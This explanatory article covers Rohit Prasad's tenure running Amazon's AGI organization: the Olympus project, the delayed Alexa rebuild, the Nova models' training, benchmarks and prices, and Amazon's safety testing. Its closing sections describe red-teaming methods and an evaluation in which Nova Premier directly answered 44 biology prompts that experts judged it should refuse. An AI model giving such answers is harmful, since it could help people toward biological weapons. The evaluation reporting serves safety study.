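# Rohit Prasad at Amazon: the AGI organization and the Nova models, 2023 to 2025

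## How Amazon's AGI organization began and what it was asked to do

Rohit Prasad ran Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) organization from mid-2023 until the end of 2025. The organization built Nova, a family of in-house foundation models that Amazon first released in December 2024. A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad mass of text, and often images, sound or video, and then adapts to many uses. A large language model, or LLM, is a foundation model that works mainly with text. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but at Amazon it was also the name of Prasad's organization.

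Prasad's background was in speech recognition. He worked at the research company BBN Technologies from 1999 to 2013, rising from staff scientist to deputy manager for speech, language and multimedia, according to The Boston Globe's *Rohit Prasad* (2022). Most of his projects there had government funding, according to the trade site Voicebot's *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI* (2021). Amazon hired him in 2013 as director of machine learning for Alexa, the voice assistant it launched the next year, and made him Alexa's head scientist in 2016. In November 2022 he became the first AI scientist to take charge of all of Alexa, Voicebot reported in *Alexa Head Scientist Rohit Prasad Promoted to Lead Alexa Overall* (2022).

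OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. Alexa then consisted of many small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules that turned spoken commands into actions. Goldman (2024) interviewed former employees for the Fortune article *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* and reported that Amazon had some early language models, but none close to ready for a product. Amazon first responded publicly in April 2023, when its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced Bedrock and Titan. Bedrock is a service through which customers rent models from several developers, and Titan is a set of Amazon's own models. A team inside AWS built Titan, according to NVIDIA, whose software the team used.

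### The email and the remit

In the summer of 2023, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in an email that Rohit Prasad would lead "a central team building our most expansive Large Language Models" and report to Jassy. The email soon leaked, and Voicebot published the text in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program*.

The new team was "central" in that it pooled people from across Amazon. Jassy acknowledged that teams around the company had already built several language models and were working on more, and said Amazon would now combine "some resources" for the most ambitious ones. Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*, that Prasad brought in researchers from Alexa's AI group and Amazon's science team. "Most expansive" referred to scale, and the team was to build models much larger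 than Titan. Alexa belonged to Dave Limp's devices and services business, so the change moved the building of Amazon's largest models out of a product division and put it directly under the chief executive.

The published text of the email does not mention AGI. The term came with Prasad's new title, which GeekWire gives as senior vice president and head scientist for artificial general intelligence. Goldman described the group's goal as human-level AGI, which put Amazon in direct competition with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Prasad used the term in the same way, at least with staff. A June 2024 memo from him, which Amazon gave to GeekWire, ends with "our quest to achieving AGI", but it also describes the vision as "practical AI solutions" for consumers and businesses. The second description fits the group's daily work better, since its assignment was to produce models that Amazon's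 shops, devices and cloud customers could use.

AWS kept Bedrock, through which it sold models to outside customers. Voicebot reported that Daniel Rausch, until then a vice president for entertainment devices and services, took over Alexa's product and business organizations, while Prasad kept part of the Alexa work. So the AGI organization built the language model for a new Alexa, and Rausch ran the product that had to use it. That November, Rausch cut several hundred Alexa jobs and told staff in a memo obtained by GeekWire that the company wanted to focus more on generative AI.

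### Why Amazon wanted models of its own

In April 2023, Jassy told CNBC that really good large models "take billions of dollars to train and many years", and that most companies would rather not go through that. *Amazon is taking on Google and Microsoft with its own generative A.I* (Bove, 2023) reported the remark alongside Amazon's plan to be a "neutral platform" for other developers' models. In September 2023, soon after Prasad's appointment, Amazon announced that it would invest $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It added another $4 billion in November 2024. Jassy's shareholder letter of April 2024 called Claude 3 "the best performing large language model in the world", in a sentence that also listed Amazon's Titan models.

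The earliest recorded reason for Amazon's heavy spending on a rival to Claude is commercial. In November 2023, people familiar with the project told Hu that homegrown models would make AWS more attractive to business customers. A year later, when Amazon unveiled Nova, *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Amazon did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other supplier. It also wanted to sharply lower the price of AI on its cloud, which would be harder with Anthropic's models alone, according to the same article. In-house models would also provide steady use for the AI chips Amazon designs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon develops video-focused AI system "Olympus" to compete with rivals*.

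When Goldman asked why Amazon had not turned to Anthropic, Prasad cited the needs of internal customers. He said the Prime Video team wanted automatic recaps of past seasons and the advertising business wanted to generate videos, and that to his knowledge Anthropic did not offer video generation. Jassy told the audience at the launch that Amazon had been getting value from the models internally and expected customers to do the same, GeekWire reported. These needs explain the Nova models of late 2024 better than they explain the decision of 2023. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, Prasad's plan in late 2023 was for four large text models and a smaller image model.

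The business analyst Ben Thompson, whom Goldman quotes, read the strategy as a bet that AI models will become a commodity. If they do, customers will choose largely on price, and a cheap in-house model pays for itself without being the best on the market. If customers keep paying for the best model available, as some people who build AI applications expect, according to Goldman, the bet looks much worse. Amazon also wanted to compete on performance. In March 2024, The Decoder's *Amazon's AI team faces pressure to outperform Anthropic's Claude models by mid-year* reported that Prasad's group was supposed to overtake the latest Claude by the middle of the year. Some employees, tired of waiting, were considering switching to Anthropic's models.

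### Olympus

The model that was supposed to overtake Claude was code-named Olympus. The technology publication The Information reported the name on November 7, 2023, and Hu's Reuters story put its size at 2 trillion parameters a day later. Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts, and their count is a rough guide to a model's size and capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best models available, reportedly had 1 trillion.

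The figure came from two people who spoke anonymously because the details were not yet public. Amazon declined to comment. Hu's sources said there was no specific release date. According to Business Today (2023), The Information expected the model to serve Amazon's online shop, Alexa and AWS, and thought Amazon might announce it as early as that December, but Amazon did not.

Later reports gave smaller numbers. By March 2024 The Decoder was describing Olympus as having "hundreds of billions of parameters". In June a former research scientist on the Alexa language model told Goldman that Olympus was "a joke" and that the largest model in progress had 470 billion. These numbers don't necessarily conflict. The Decoder's later article said that the plan in late 2023 included both a model of 400 billion parameters and one of 2 trillion. A reasonable guess is that "Olympus" was the name of the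 programme and that its largest model was still only planned.

James Hamilton, a distinguished engineer at Amazon, said in a talk in early 2024 that the company had within the past year trained a model of 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of data, at a cost of $65 million; the analyst's tracker *Amazon Nova (formerly Olympus)* reproduces the account. The model was dense, so it used every parameter to process every token. The computing needed to train such a model grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens. A dense model of 2 trillion parameters would therefore have cost about $650 million, ten times as much, on the same data and at the same prices, and a model that size would normally need more data. A sparse model, which uses only part of the network for each token, would have been cheaper. At its reported size, Olympus would have been much larger than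 any model Amazon is known to have trained by then.

It is uncertain what became of Olympus. In late November 2024 The Information described an Olympus that could process images and video as well as text and could find a particular basketball shot in an archive of footage. Christy (2024), in *Amazon develops video AI model, The Information reports*, noted that Amazon did not respond when Reuters asked about it outside business hours. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reportedly develops new multimodal language model* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether this was the 2023 model, a new version of it or a different system. Amazon announced Nova the following week. The tracker that reproduces Hamilton's figures treats Nova as Olympus under a new name. The timing and the video features make that plausible, but it is an outside analyst's identification, and there is no public evidence that Amazon ever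 finished a model with 2 trillion parameters.

### The rebuilt Alexa

Most people would have first encountered the group's work through Alexa. In September 2023, Limp showed reporters a version that held a conversation after the phrase "Alexa, let's chat", talked about his favourite football team and drafted a message to his friends. Prasad called the new assistant a "super agent". Amazon promised to release a free preview in the United States soon.

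The new Alexa was not released as planned. Goldman's article of June 2024, based on interviews with more than a dozen former employees, is the fullest account of why. They said the demonstration model failed the company's own "go/no-go criteria" for release. Language models invent facts and sometimes produce offensive text, and they were unreliable at sending the right command to a lamp or a music service, which Alexa already did well. One former manager thought Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a time, but he said that until he lost his job in November 2023, his superiors wanted to abandon the old one.

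The former employees also described a shortage of data. Alexa's customers had spent years giving it short commands, which are poor material for teaching a model to converse, so the teams had to generate artificial dialogues. The Alexa model had about 100 billion parameters and had trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's contemporary Llama 3. For fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, the AGI organization had collected around 1 million examples, half of them high quality, while Meta had used 10 million. Most of the available Nvidia chips were older A100s rather than H100s.

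The split between the AGI organization and the product teams made things worse. Alexa had separate domains for home, music, shopping and so on, and each domain's team wanted to fine-tune the shared model for its own requests. Improving the model at music could make it worse at controlling the home, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One scientist compared tuning for twelve domains to "a lottery". A former researcher said that Prasad and other leaders pressed the team to "get some magic" out of the model.

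An Amazon spokesperson called the former researchers' details "dated" and said that the company had hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips. She denied that Alexa had lost out to other projects and that privacy concerns had kept Claude out of it, but declined to give evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude. The critics' accounts also call for some caution. All of them had left Amazon, some through layoffs, and all but one were anonymous. The exception, Mihail Eric, had left in July 2021, before the events in question. But many of the others had left within the previous six months, and the delay itself is not in dispute. The new Alexa was still unreleased in November 2024, when Fortune (2024) again described technical and bureaucratic obstacles. It came out in 2025 as Alexa+. By December of that year Claude was answering some of its queries, according to Goldman (2025), in *Amazon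 CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, so Amazon relied partly on another company's model even for its own assistant.

### Alexa veterans and the hires of 2024

Critics saw the staffing as part of the explanation. The Information reported in 2024 that the AGI organization consisted almost entirely of staff and executives from Alexa, apart from several dozen people from the startup Adept. A former senior Alexa employee told the publication that Prasad had brought along about 8,000 of the 10,000 people under him. That number comes from one person and is hard to reconcile with Goldman's description of Alexa in mid-2024 as still a giant division with hundreds of employees in each domain. The share of leaders who came from Alexa is better documented. According to *Amazon Org Chart* (Wayt, 2025), eight of Prasad's ten direct reports in June 2025 had come from Alexa.

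The complaint behind these figures was that people who had built a system of commands and rules were now in charge of a different technology. "It seems the leadership doesn't know anything about LLMs," one former Alexa scientist told Goldman, citing deadlines of two days for work that needed far longer. In its published replies, Amazon addressed chips, priorities and Claude, but not who led the group. When Amazon hurriedly formed a central AI team in 2023, it was bound to draw on Alexa, which employed so many of its language specialists, but it had more choice two years later, when it relied on Alexa for nearly all of the senior posts.

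In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept and a former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, along with four of his co-founders and other staff. Adept built agents, AI systems that operate software on a user's behalf. Amazon took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's models, agent technology and some of its data rather than buying the company, which continued independently with about 20 employees. US regulators were already examining a similar deal between Microsoft and the startup Inflection. Luan reported to Prasad as head of the AGI Autonomy team and also took over an existing group that worked on automating business processes.

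Amazon made a second, similar deal at the end of August, when it licensed the models of Covariant, a maker of AI for warehouse robots, and hired its founders Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan with about a quarter of the staff. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024), they joined the team that develops robots for Amazon's warehouses, which was outside Prasad's organization. But Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, took over Amazon's frontier model research when Prasad left.

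In December 2024, a week after the Nova launch, Amazon announced the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, which brought together Luan's and Abbeel's work. The Decoder's *Amazon opens new AI agent research lab in San Francisco* reported that Luan ran the lab, that its first staff were former Adept employees, and that Abbeel was to work closely with them. The lab was assigned longer-term research on agents that can act both in software and in the physical world. It became known as the AGI Lab and lasted until July 2026.

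## The Nova models: what was built and how well it performed

Amazon released the Nova models in three rounds. The first came in December 2024 at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. Larger and more specialized models followed during 2025, and a second generation, Nova 2, came at re:Invent that December. In the table, context length is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once.

| Model | Released | Input | Output | Context length | Purpose |
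|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | December 2024 | Text | Text | 128,000 | Fast, very cheap text tasks |
| Nova Lite | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | 300,000 | Cheap document and video processing |
| Nova Pro | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | 300,000 | Harder general tasks |
| Nova Canvas | December 2024 | Text, images | Images | – | Making and editing pictures |
| Nova Reel | December 2024 | Text, images | Six-second videos | – | Advertising and marketing |
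| Nova Sonic | 2025 | Speech | Speech | – | Voice conversation |
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | 1 million | Complex tasks, teaching smaller models |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | 1 million | Everyday reasoning |
| Nova 2 Pro (preview) | December 2025 | Text, images, video, audio | Text | 1 million | Long, multi-step work |
| Nova 2 Omni (preview) | December 2025 | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images | 1 million | Mixed-media work in one model |
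| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | Speech, text | Speech, text | 1 million | Voice conversation with use of software tools |

Nova Act, which became generally available in December 2025, is a service for building agents that operate a web browser. A developer describes a job in plain language or Python code, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and collects data. Amazon (2025) put its reliability at 90% in workflows that early customers had built. The customers had already adjusted those workflows, so the figure is a poor guide to how an agent would do on an unfamiliar site.

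Some of the models came later than planned or had fewer capabilities. At the 2024 launch, Amazon (2024) promised Premier for the first quarter of 2025, but it came out on April 30. Amazon also promised a context length of more than 2 million tokens for early 2025, but the longest in the table is 1 million. The third promise was an "any-to-any" model for the middle of the year that would accept and produce text, images, audio and video. Omni, the closest model to this, arrived in December as a preview and produces only text and images.

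In his memo on Prasad's departure, which Amazon published, Jassy credited him with "twelve state-of-the-art foundation models". The table lists eleven. Jassy did not name the twelve, but AWS's catalogue of Amazon models includes one more, Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which turns text, images and video into lists of numbers for use in search. Adding it brings the total to twelve, although Nova 2 Pro and Omni were still previews when Jassy wrote the memo.

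### How Amazon trained the models, and what it withheld

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, a technical report (Amazon, 2025), gives the fullest account of the training. Micro, Lite and Pro are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Amazon first trained them on a large mixture of text and other media in more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on 15. It then fine-tuned them on instructions paired with good responses. In the last stage, people compared answers, and Amazon adjusted the models towards the preferred ones. It did this partly with a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict those preferences and scores new answers.

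Canvas and Reel are diffusion models. In training, an encoder compresses each picture or video into a smaller set of numbers, and the model learns to remove noise from that compressed version. To make a picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the customer's prompt. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

Amazon trained the Nova models on its own Trainium1 chips and on Nvidia's A100s and H100s, with parallel training runs to check that models from both kinds of hardware performed equally well. One of the commercial motives for Nova was to keep Amazon's chips in steady use. Restarting a failed run on the Trainium clusters took 6.5 minutes on average.

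Amazon did not publish how many parameters any of these models has, how many tokens it trained them on, or how much computing and money it used, so outsiders cannot work out how Nova relates to Olympus. It described the training data only as licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available. Amazon disclosed even less about the second generation. Its technical report, *Amazon Nova 2*, covers test scores, prompts and safety evaluations, but not the training data, the chips or how Amazon trained the models to reason.

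### Distillation, extended thinking and Forge

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one on a chosen task. The customer supplies prompts typical of its work, Premier answers them, and Bedrock fine-tunes Micro, Lite or Pro on the answers. The customer then runs only the small model, which is faster and cheaper. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) describes a version of Pro distilled from Premier to choose software tools and call them correctly. It was 20% more accurate than the ordinary Pro and matched Premier. AWS ran this test itself, on one narrow task. A distilled model also tends to inherit the weaknesses of the model it imitates, and Premier had several, as its scores below show.

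Amazon added extended thinking in Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni. When a developer switches it on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a setting of low, medium or high controls how much of this work it does. The model uses each step to produce the next, so it can break up a problem that it would often get wrong in a single attempt. The extra text takes time and money, so a developer might leave extended thinking off for simple requests. On the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Nova 2 Pro scored 42 without reasoning and 62 at the medium setting, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Steps Forward*. Premier had scored 32, so about two thirds of the gain over Premier came only with reasoning on.

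Forge, a service priced at $100,000 a year, lets a company train its own version of Nova. Prasad told theCUBE, a technology video outlet, that companies had three imperfect options before Forge: lightly fine-tuning a closed model, training an open-weights model further without access to its original data, or building a model from scratch at great expense. Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. The Alexa teams had also encountered this problem.

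AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes the process. The customer picks a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved early, midway or late in training), uploads its own data and chooses how much of Amazon's data to mix in. According to AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*, Amazon's data consists of synthetic examples covering code, mathematics, conversation and other general skills. At a setting of 75%, three quarters of the training examples come from the customer and the rest from Amazon. Amazon's examples give the model practice in its existing skills while it learns new ones. The customer can also add reinforcement learning, in which its own software scores the model's attempts. It then runs the finished model on Bedrock.

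*Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (AWS, 2026) describes how an AWS team in China tested mixing customer data with Amazon's data when training Nova 2 Lite to classify customers' comments. Training on customer data alone raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones, by 17 points, from 0.387 to 0.554. But its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability covering 57 subjects, fell from 0.75 to 0.47. With a mix of 75% customer data and 25% Amazon data, the F1 gain was 12 points and MMLU accuracy was 0.74. These results support mixing, but the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't support Prasad's further claim that companies do best to add their data at the earliest stages.

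Prasad's main customer example was Reddit, which had used Forge to build a replacement for about six separate content moderation models. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) also named Booking.com and Nimbus Therapeutics as early customers. Prasad said most of a customer's training would carry over to the next version of Nova, but that reinforcement learning was harder to transfer and his teams were still working on it.

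### Scores beside rivals

At the 2024 launch, Amazon said that Nova Pro was equal to or better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on 17 of 20 benchmarks, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 of 21, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 9 of 20. These counts depend on a generous definition of "equal". Amazon treated two models as equal if the 95% confidence intervals around their scores overlapped. For a score S on a test of N questions, its technical report calculates the interval as

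S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N).

On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, Nova Pro scored 46.9%, with an interval from 42.3% to 51.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.1% in Amazon's own test, with an interval starting at 50.5%. The two models count as equal because their intervals overlap, but a direct test of the eight-point difference would find it statistically significant.

Nova Pro's results were still respectable. Its 85.9% on MMLU matched Gemini 1.5 Pro and was about three points behind GPT-4o and Claude, based on the scores those models' developers had published. For Canvas and Reel, Amazon hired an outside vendor to run blind comparisons. Raters preferred Canvas's images to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 by 54.5% to 39.1%, but Canvas nearly tied with Google's Imagen 3, 48.2% to 46.5%.

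Premier was weaker against its contemporaries. *Amazon Nova Premier* (Amazon, 2025) reported that the model resolved 42.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 38.0% for GPT-4.5. On the harder "Diamond" subset of GPQA, Premier scored 57.1%, compared with 68.0% for Claude with its reasoning mode off and 71.4% for GPT-4.5. Premier led both on a test of reading documents, and Artificial Analysis measured it as the fastest of the three.

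The second generation closed much of the gap. The table shows the percentage scores Amazon reported for Nova 2 Pro. Amazon ran most of the tests on its own model. It took rivals' scores from their developers, public leaderboards or Artificial Analysis, which ran the telecom test on all four models.

| Test | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
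| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.2 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer-service agent) | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |

With extra computing during the test, Nova 2 Pro's software score rose to 70.0%, but Claude's rose to 82.0%. Overall, Nova 2 Pro was very good at following instructions and using tools but clearly behind at programming. It also trailed on the Intelligence Index, scoring 62 at medium reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 73. Artificial Analysis had not yet tested Nova 2 Pro at the high setting.

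Results for speech and images were also mixed. Nova 2 Sonic got 6.5% of words wrong when transcribing recordings in seven languages, compared with 8.4% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. But listeners preferred GPT-Realtime's replies in Hindi and Portuguese, and Artificial Analysis found that Sonic took 1.39 seconds to start speaking, compared with 0.98 for GPT-Realtime. Raters strongly preferred Omni's images to Canvas's, but Omni won only 42.3% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT Image-1, counting ties as half a win.

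### What the models cost

Amazon's main selling point was price for a given level of performance. At the 2024 launch, it said that Micro, Lite and Pro were at least 75% cheaper than the best models in their classes on Bedrock. A company that handles a million customer questions a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would use 2 billion input tokens and 500 million output tokens a month. The prices below come from DeepLearning.AI's *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, and the MMLU scores come from Amazon's technical report.

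| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Monthly cost | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | $0.06 | $0.24 | $240 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 | $0.30 | $300 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $600 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4.00 | $3,600 | 80.3 |

Nova Lite costs 93% less than Claude 3.5 Haiku here, for about the same MMLU score, so Amazon's claim holds easily. But the claim covered only models on Bedrock, which did not offer Gemini or GPT-4o mini. Nova Lite costs only 20% less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a saving that might not be enough to make a company switch clouds.

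The second generation was more capable but more expensive. Nova 2 Lite launched at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*. The same month of questions would cost $1,850, nearly eight times as much as with the first Lite, and extended thinking would raise the cost further by adding output tokens. Amazon instead compared the model with Premier, saying Nova 2 Lite did better on multi-step problems at a seventh of the cost.

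### Prasad's case against benchmarks

Shortly before the Nova 2 launch, Prasad told the journalist Alex Heath that he wanted "real-world utility" and that "None of these benchmarks are real" (Heath, 2025, *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*). He argued that a real comparison would need every developer to use the same training data, with the test questions kept completely out of it. He said that neither was happening and that the tests were getting noisy.

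The point about held-out questions is sound, because many benchmark questions are public and a model trained on them may recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Amazon's own figures also show some noise. It reported a score of 56.9% for Premier on the document test OCRBench-v2 in April 2025 and 61.2% in December. The requirement of equal training data is less convincing. It matters to a researcher comparing training methods, but a customer is choosing between finished models, and using better data is a legitimate way to build a better model.

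Heath called the argument "convenient" for Amazon, because the previous Nova flagship ranked 79th on LMArena when the two men spoke. LMArena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak, and Prasad's strongest objection is much weaker there. He could fairly reply that developers can tune a model to please voters, and that public votes are little evidence of how well a model processes invoices. The ranking shows that people tended to prefer many other models' answers to general questions, but it doesn't show that Nova was a bad purchase for work like invoice processing.

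Leaked questions could explain Nova's lower scores on other tests only if they had helped rivals more than Amazon, and Prasad gave no evidence of that in his quoted remarks. The test closest to his standard in the Nova 2 report is MCP Atlas, which measures how well agents combine software tools. Amazon reported it as a blind evaluation. Nova 2 Lite completed 24.6% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5 Mini's 22.2%. Amazon gave no score for Nova 2 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 54.1%.

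Prasad's alternative was to judge models by their use in production. He told theCUBE that new models often look great on public benchmarks and then disappoint customers because they lack knowledge of the customer's business. That is plausible, and a good reason to offer Forge. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than the evidence Amazon gave for Nova's usefulness, such as the Reddit example and Jassy's statement that tens of thousands of companies used the models. Amazon also continued to rely on public benchmarks. When AWS wanted to show that Forge preserved a model's general abilities, it used MMLU.

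## What Prasad said about AGI, and how Amazon tested Nova for danger

Rohit Prasad says he was working towards general-purpose AI long before ChatGPT. In talks during his years at Alexa, he called the goal "generalizable intelligence", and his biography from the Illinois Institute of Technology's Institute of Design describes his Alexa team as "advancing generalizable AI". He gave some modest early examples in an interview with the news site Semafor, *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?* (Albergotti, 2023). He recalled models that helped Alexa learn new languages and subjects, and a 2020 talk about an assistant that could tell a shopper how many pockets a pair of trousers had.

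In the same interview, Prasad defined AGI as AI that is "capable of any tasks that you want it to do" and learns with minimal human input. His definition didn't specify how well the system must perform. He treated AGI as a matter of degree. He put humans at "the highest echelon" of generalized intelligence, called Alexa one of the biggest manifestations of AGI, and described it as a "super intelligence that works on your behalf". By the usual definition, the Alexa of 2023 fell far short of AGI.

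He called large language models "a waypoint" towards AGI. They lacked unlimited memory, could not calculate reliably without a tool and could reason only over short stretches, but he expected developers to overcome these limits.

In September 2024, TIME named Prasad one of the 100 most influential people in AI. AGI was his "north star", according to its profile, but he wrote to the magazine that the number of years it would take was not important and that what mattered was pursuing "the most advanced, trusted and sustainable AI". Another Amazon executive, Vishal Sharma, had argued that spring that AGI was unlikely to arrive at a single moment, AI Business reported in *Amazon's VP of AGI* (2024). A target date means less if AGI comes by degrees, but a developer still needs some idea of timing to know how soon it will need stronger safeguards.

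On December 9, 2024, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco, Prasad addressed developers' debate over whether new language models were improving less than earlier ones had. "Every time we come close to a wall, there's a new dimension," he said, according to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's top AI exec says industry concerns ... are overblown*. He was arguing from past experience and did not name the next dimension, though extended thinking in Nova 2 was a later example. Brice (2024) reported in *Amazon's AGI boss* that he also argued people no longer needed a PhD in machine learning to build with AI.

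None of these later remarks changed the definition he gave in 2023. Prasad said little about risk. He told Albergotti that language models "still hallucinate a bit" and that Amazon had to align them carefully before connecting them to real devices. By alignment he mostly meant accuracy and usefulness, such as offering to turn down the thermostat when a customer says it is hot. He was optimistic that AI would create new kinds of jobs, and said the planet would be much better "if AGI does its things right". He did not discuss weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control in these interviews. Amazon set out its positions on such dangers in company documents.

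### Everyday safeguards

Amazon groups the ordinary risks of its models under eight headings: fairness, safety, privacy and security, controllability, veracity and robustness, explainability, transparency, and governance. Controllability means being able to monitor and steer a model. Veracity and robustness mean giving correct answers even when the input is odd or hostile.

Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* reproduces Amazon's account of how it applied these ideas to Nova. Amazon screened the training data and removed some personal information. In the later stages of training, it used a reward model that scored answers only on responsible AI. Once a model is in use, one filter checks each prompt and another checks each answer. Amazon also adds a watermark and C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, to generated pictures and videos. Metadata is easy to strip,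 so a watermark in the picture itself is a useful backup.

Amazon also used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It hired ActiveFence and Innodata for general attacks, and specialists including Deloitte and the Gomes Group for biological and chemical risks. An automated system generated new hostile prompts from known ones, including attacks in several languages, over several turns of conversation, or with images.

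Amazon said the Nova models responded safely to more than 90% of about 2,400 harmful prompts on subjects such as self-harm and violence. Up to about 240 responses may therefore have been unsafe. The prompts are proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how hard they were.

### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon handles the most severe risks under a separate policy, the Frontier Model Safety Framework. The policy began with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge that Amazon and other developers endorsed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris. Amazon released the framework for that summit in February 2025, after taking advice from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Common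 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the framework among twelve such policies.

The framework has three "critical capability thresholds". A model crosses the first if its expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. For both, the help must go materially beyond what people can get from public research and existing tools, a difference that researchers call uplift. A model crosses the third if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

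These thresholds are high. A model that made AI researchers ten times as productive would not cross the third if it still needed them. The framework also sets no test score for crossing a threshold, so Amazon has to judge whether a model has crossed one from several kinds of evidence.

Amazon promised to test each frontier model in two stages before release. The first, a "maximal capability" evaluation, looks for the most dangerous things the model can do. The second checks whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers must report it to the senior vice president of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Amazon must then add measures to stop people from drawing out the dangerous capability and to protect the model's weights from theft. Senior leaders review the results and decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards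 are inadequate, Amazon must hold the model back.

Prasad was the senior vice president in Nova's case, so the framework gave him a formal safety role, even though he rarely spoke about safety. It also left the final decision entirely inside the company. Under the Seoul commitments, a company would not develop the model at all in the extreme case, whereas Amazon's framework commits it only to not deploying the model.

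### Testing for weapons risks

Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team published two evaluations under the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) appeared in July 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) appeared on January 27, 2026, after Prasad had left. The team found both models below all three thresholds and safe for public release. Each model had been on sale for weeks when its evaluation appeared.

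The table gives the main automated scores as percentages, all from the later evaluation.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry knowledge) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA (correcting laboratory procedures) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in protocols, open-ended) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
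| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), unguided | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Premier scored only slightly higher than Pro on knowledge but much higher on laboratory procedures. On the virology test, Premier and Nova 2 Lite beat the average expert virologist, who scored 22.1% with internet access. A model that does well on written problems may still be unable to guide a novice through the physical work, so the framework also calls for studies with people.

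To test Premier, the outside evaluator Nemesys Insights wrote 120 biology prompts, and three experts graded each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Those 44 were 61% of the prompts it should have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

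Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. That finding is much less reassuring than the overall verdict that Premier was safe for public release. The study also had no comparison group working without the model, so it could not measure uplift, which the threshold depends on. The team called the analysis limited and exploratory and promised more rigorous studies.

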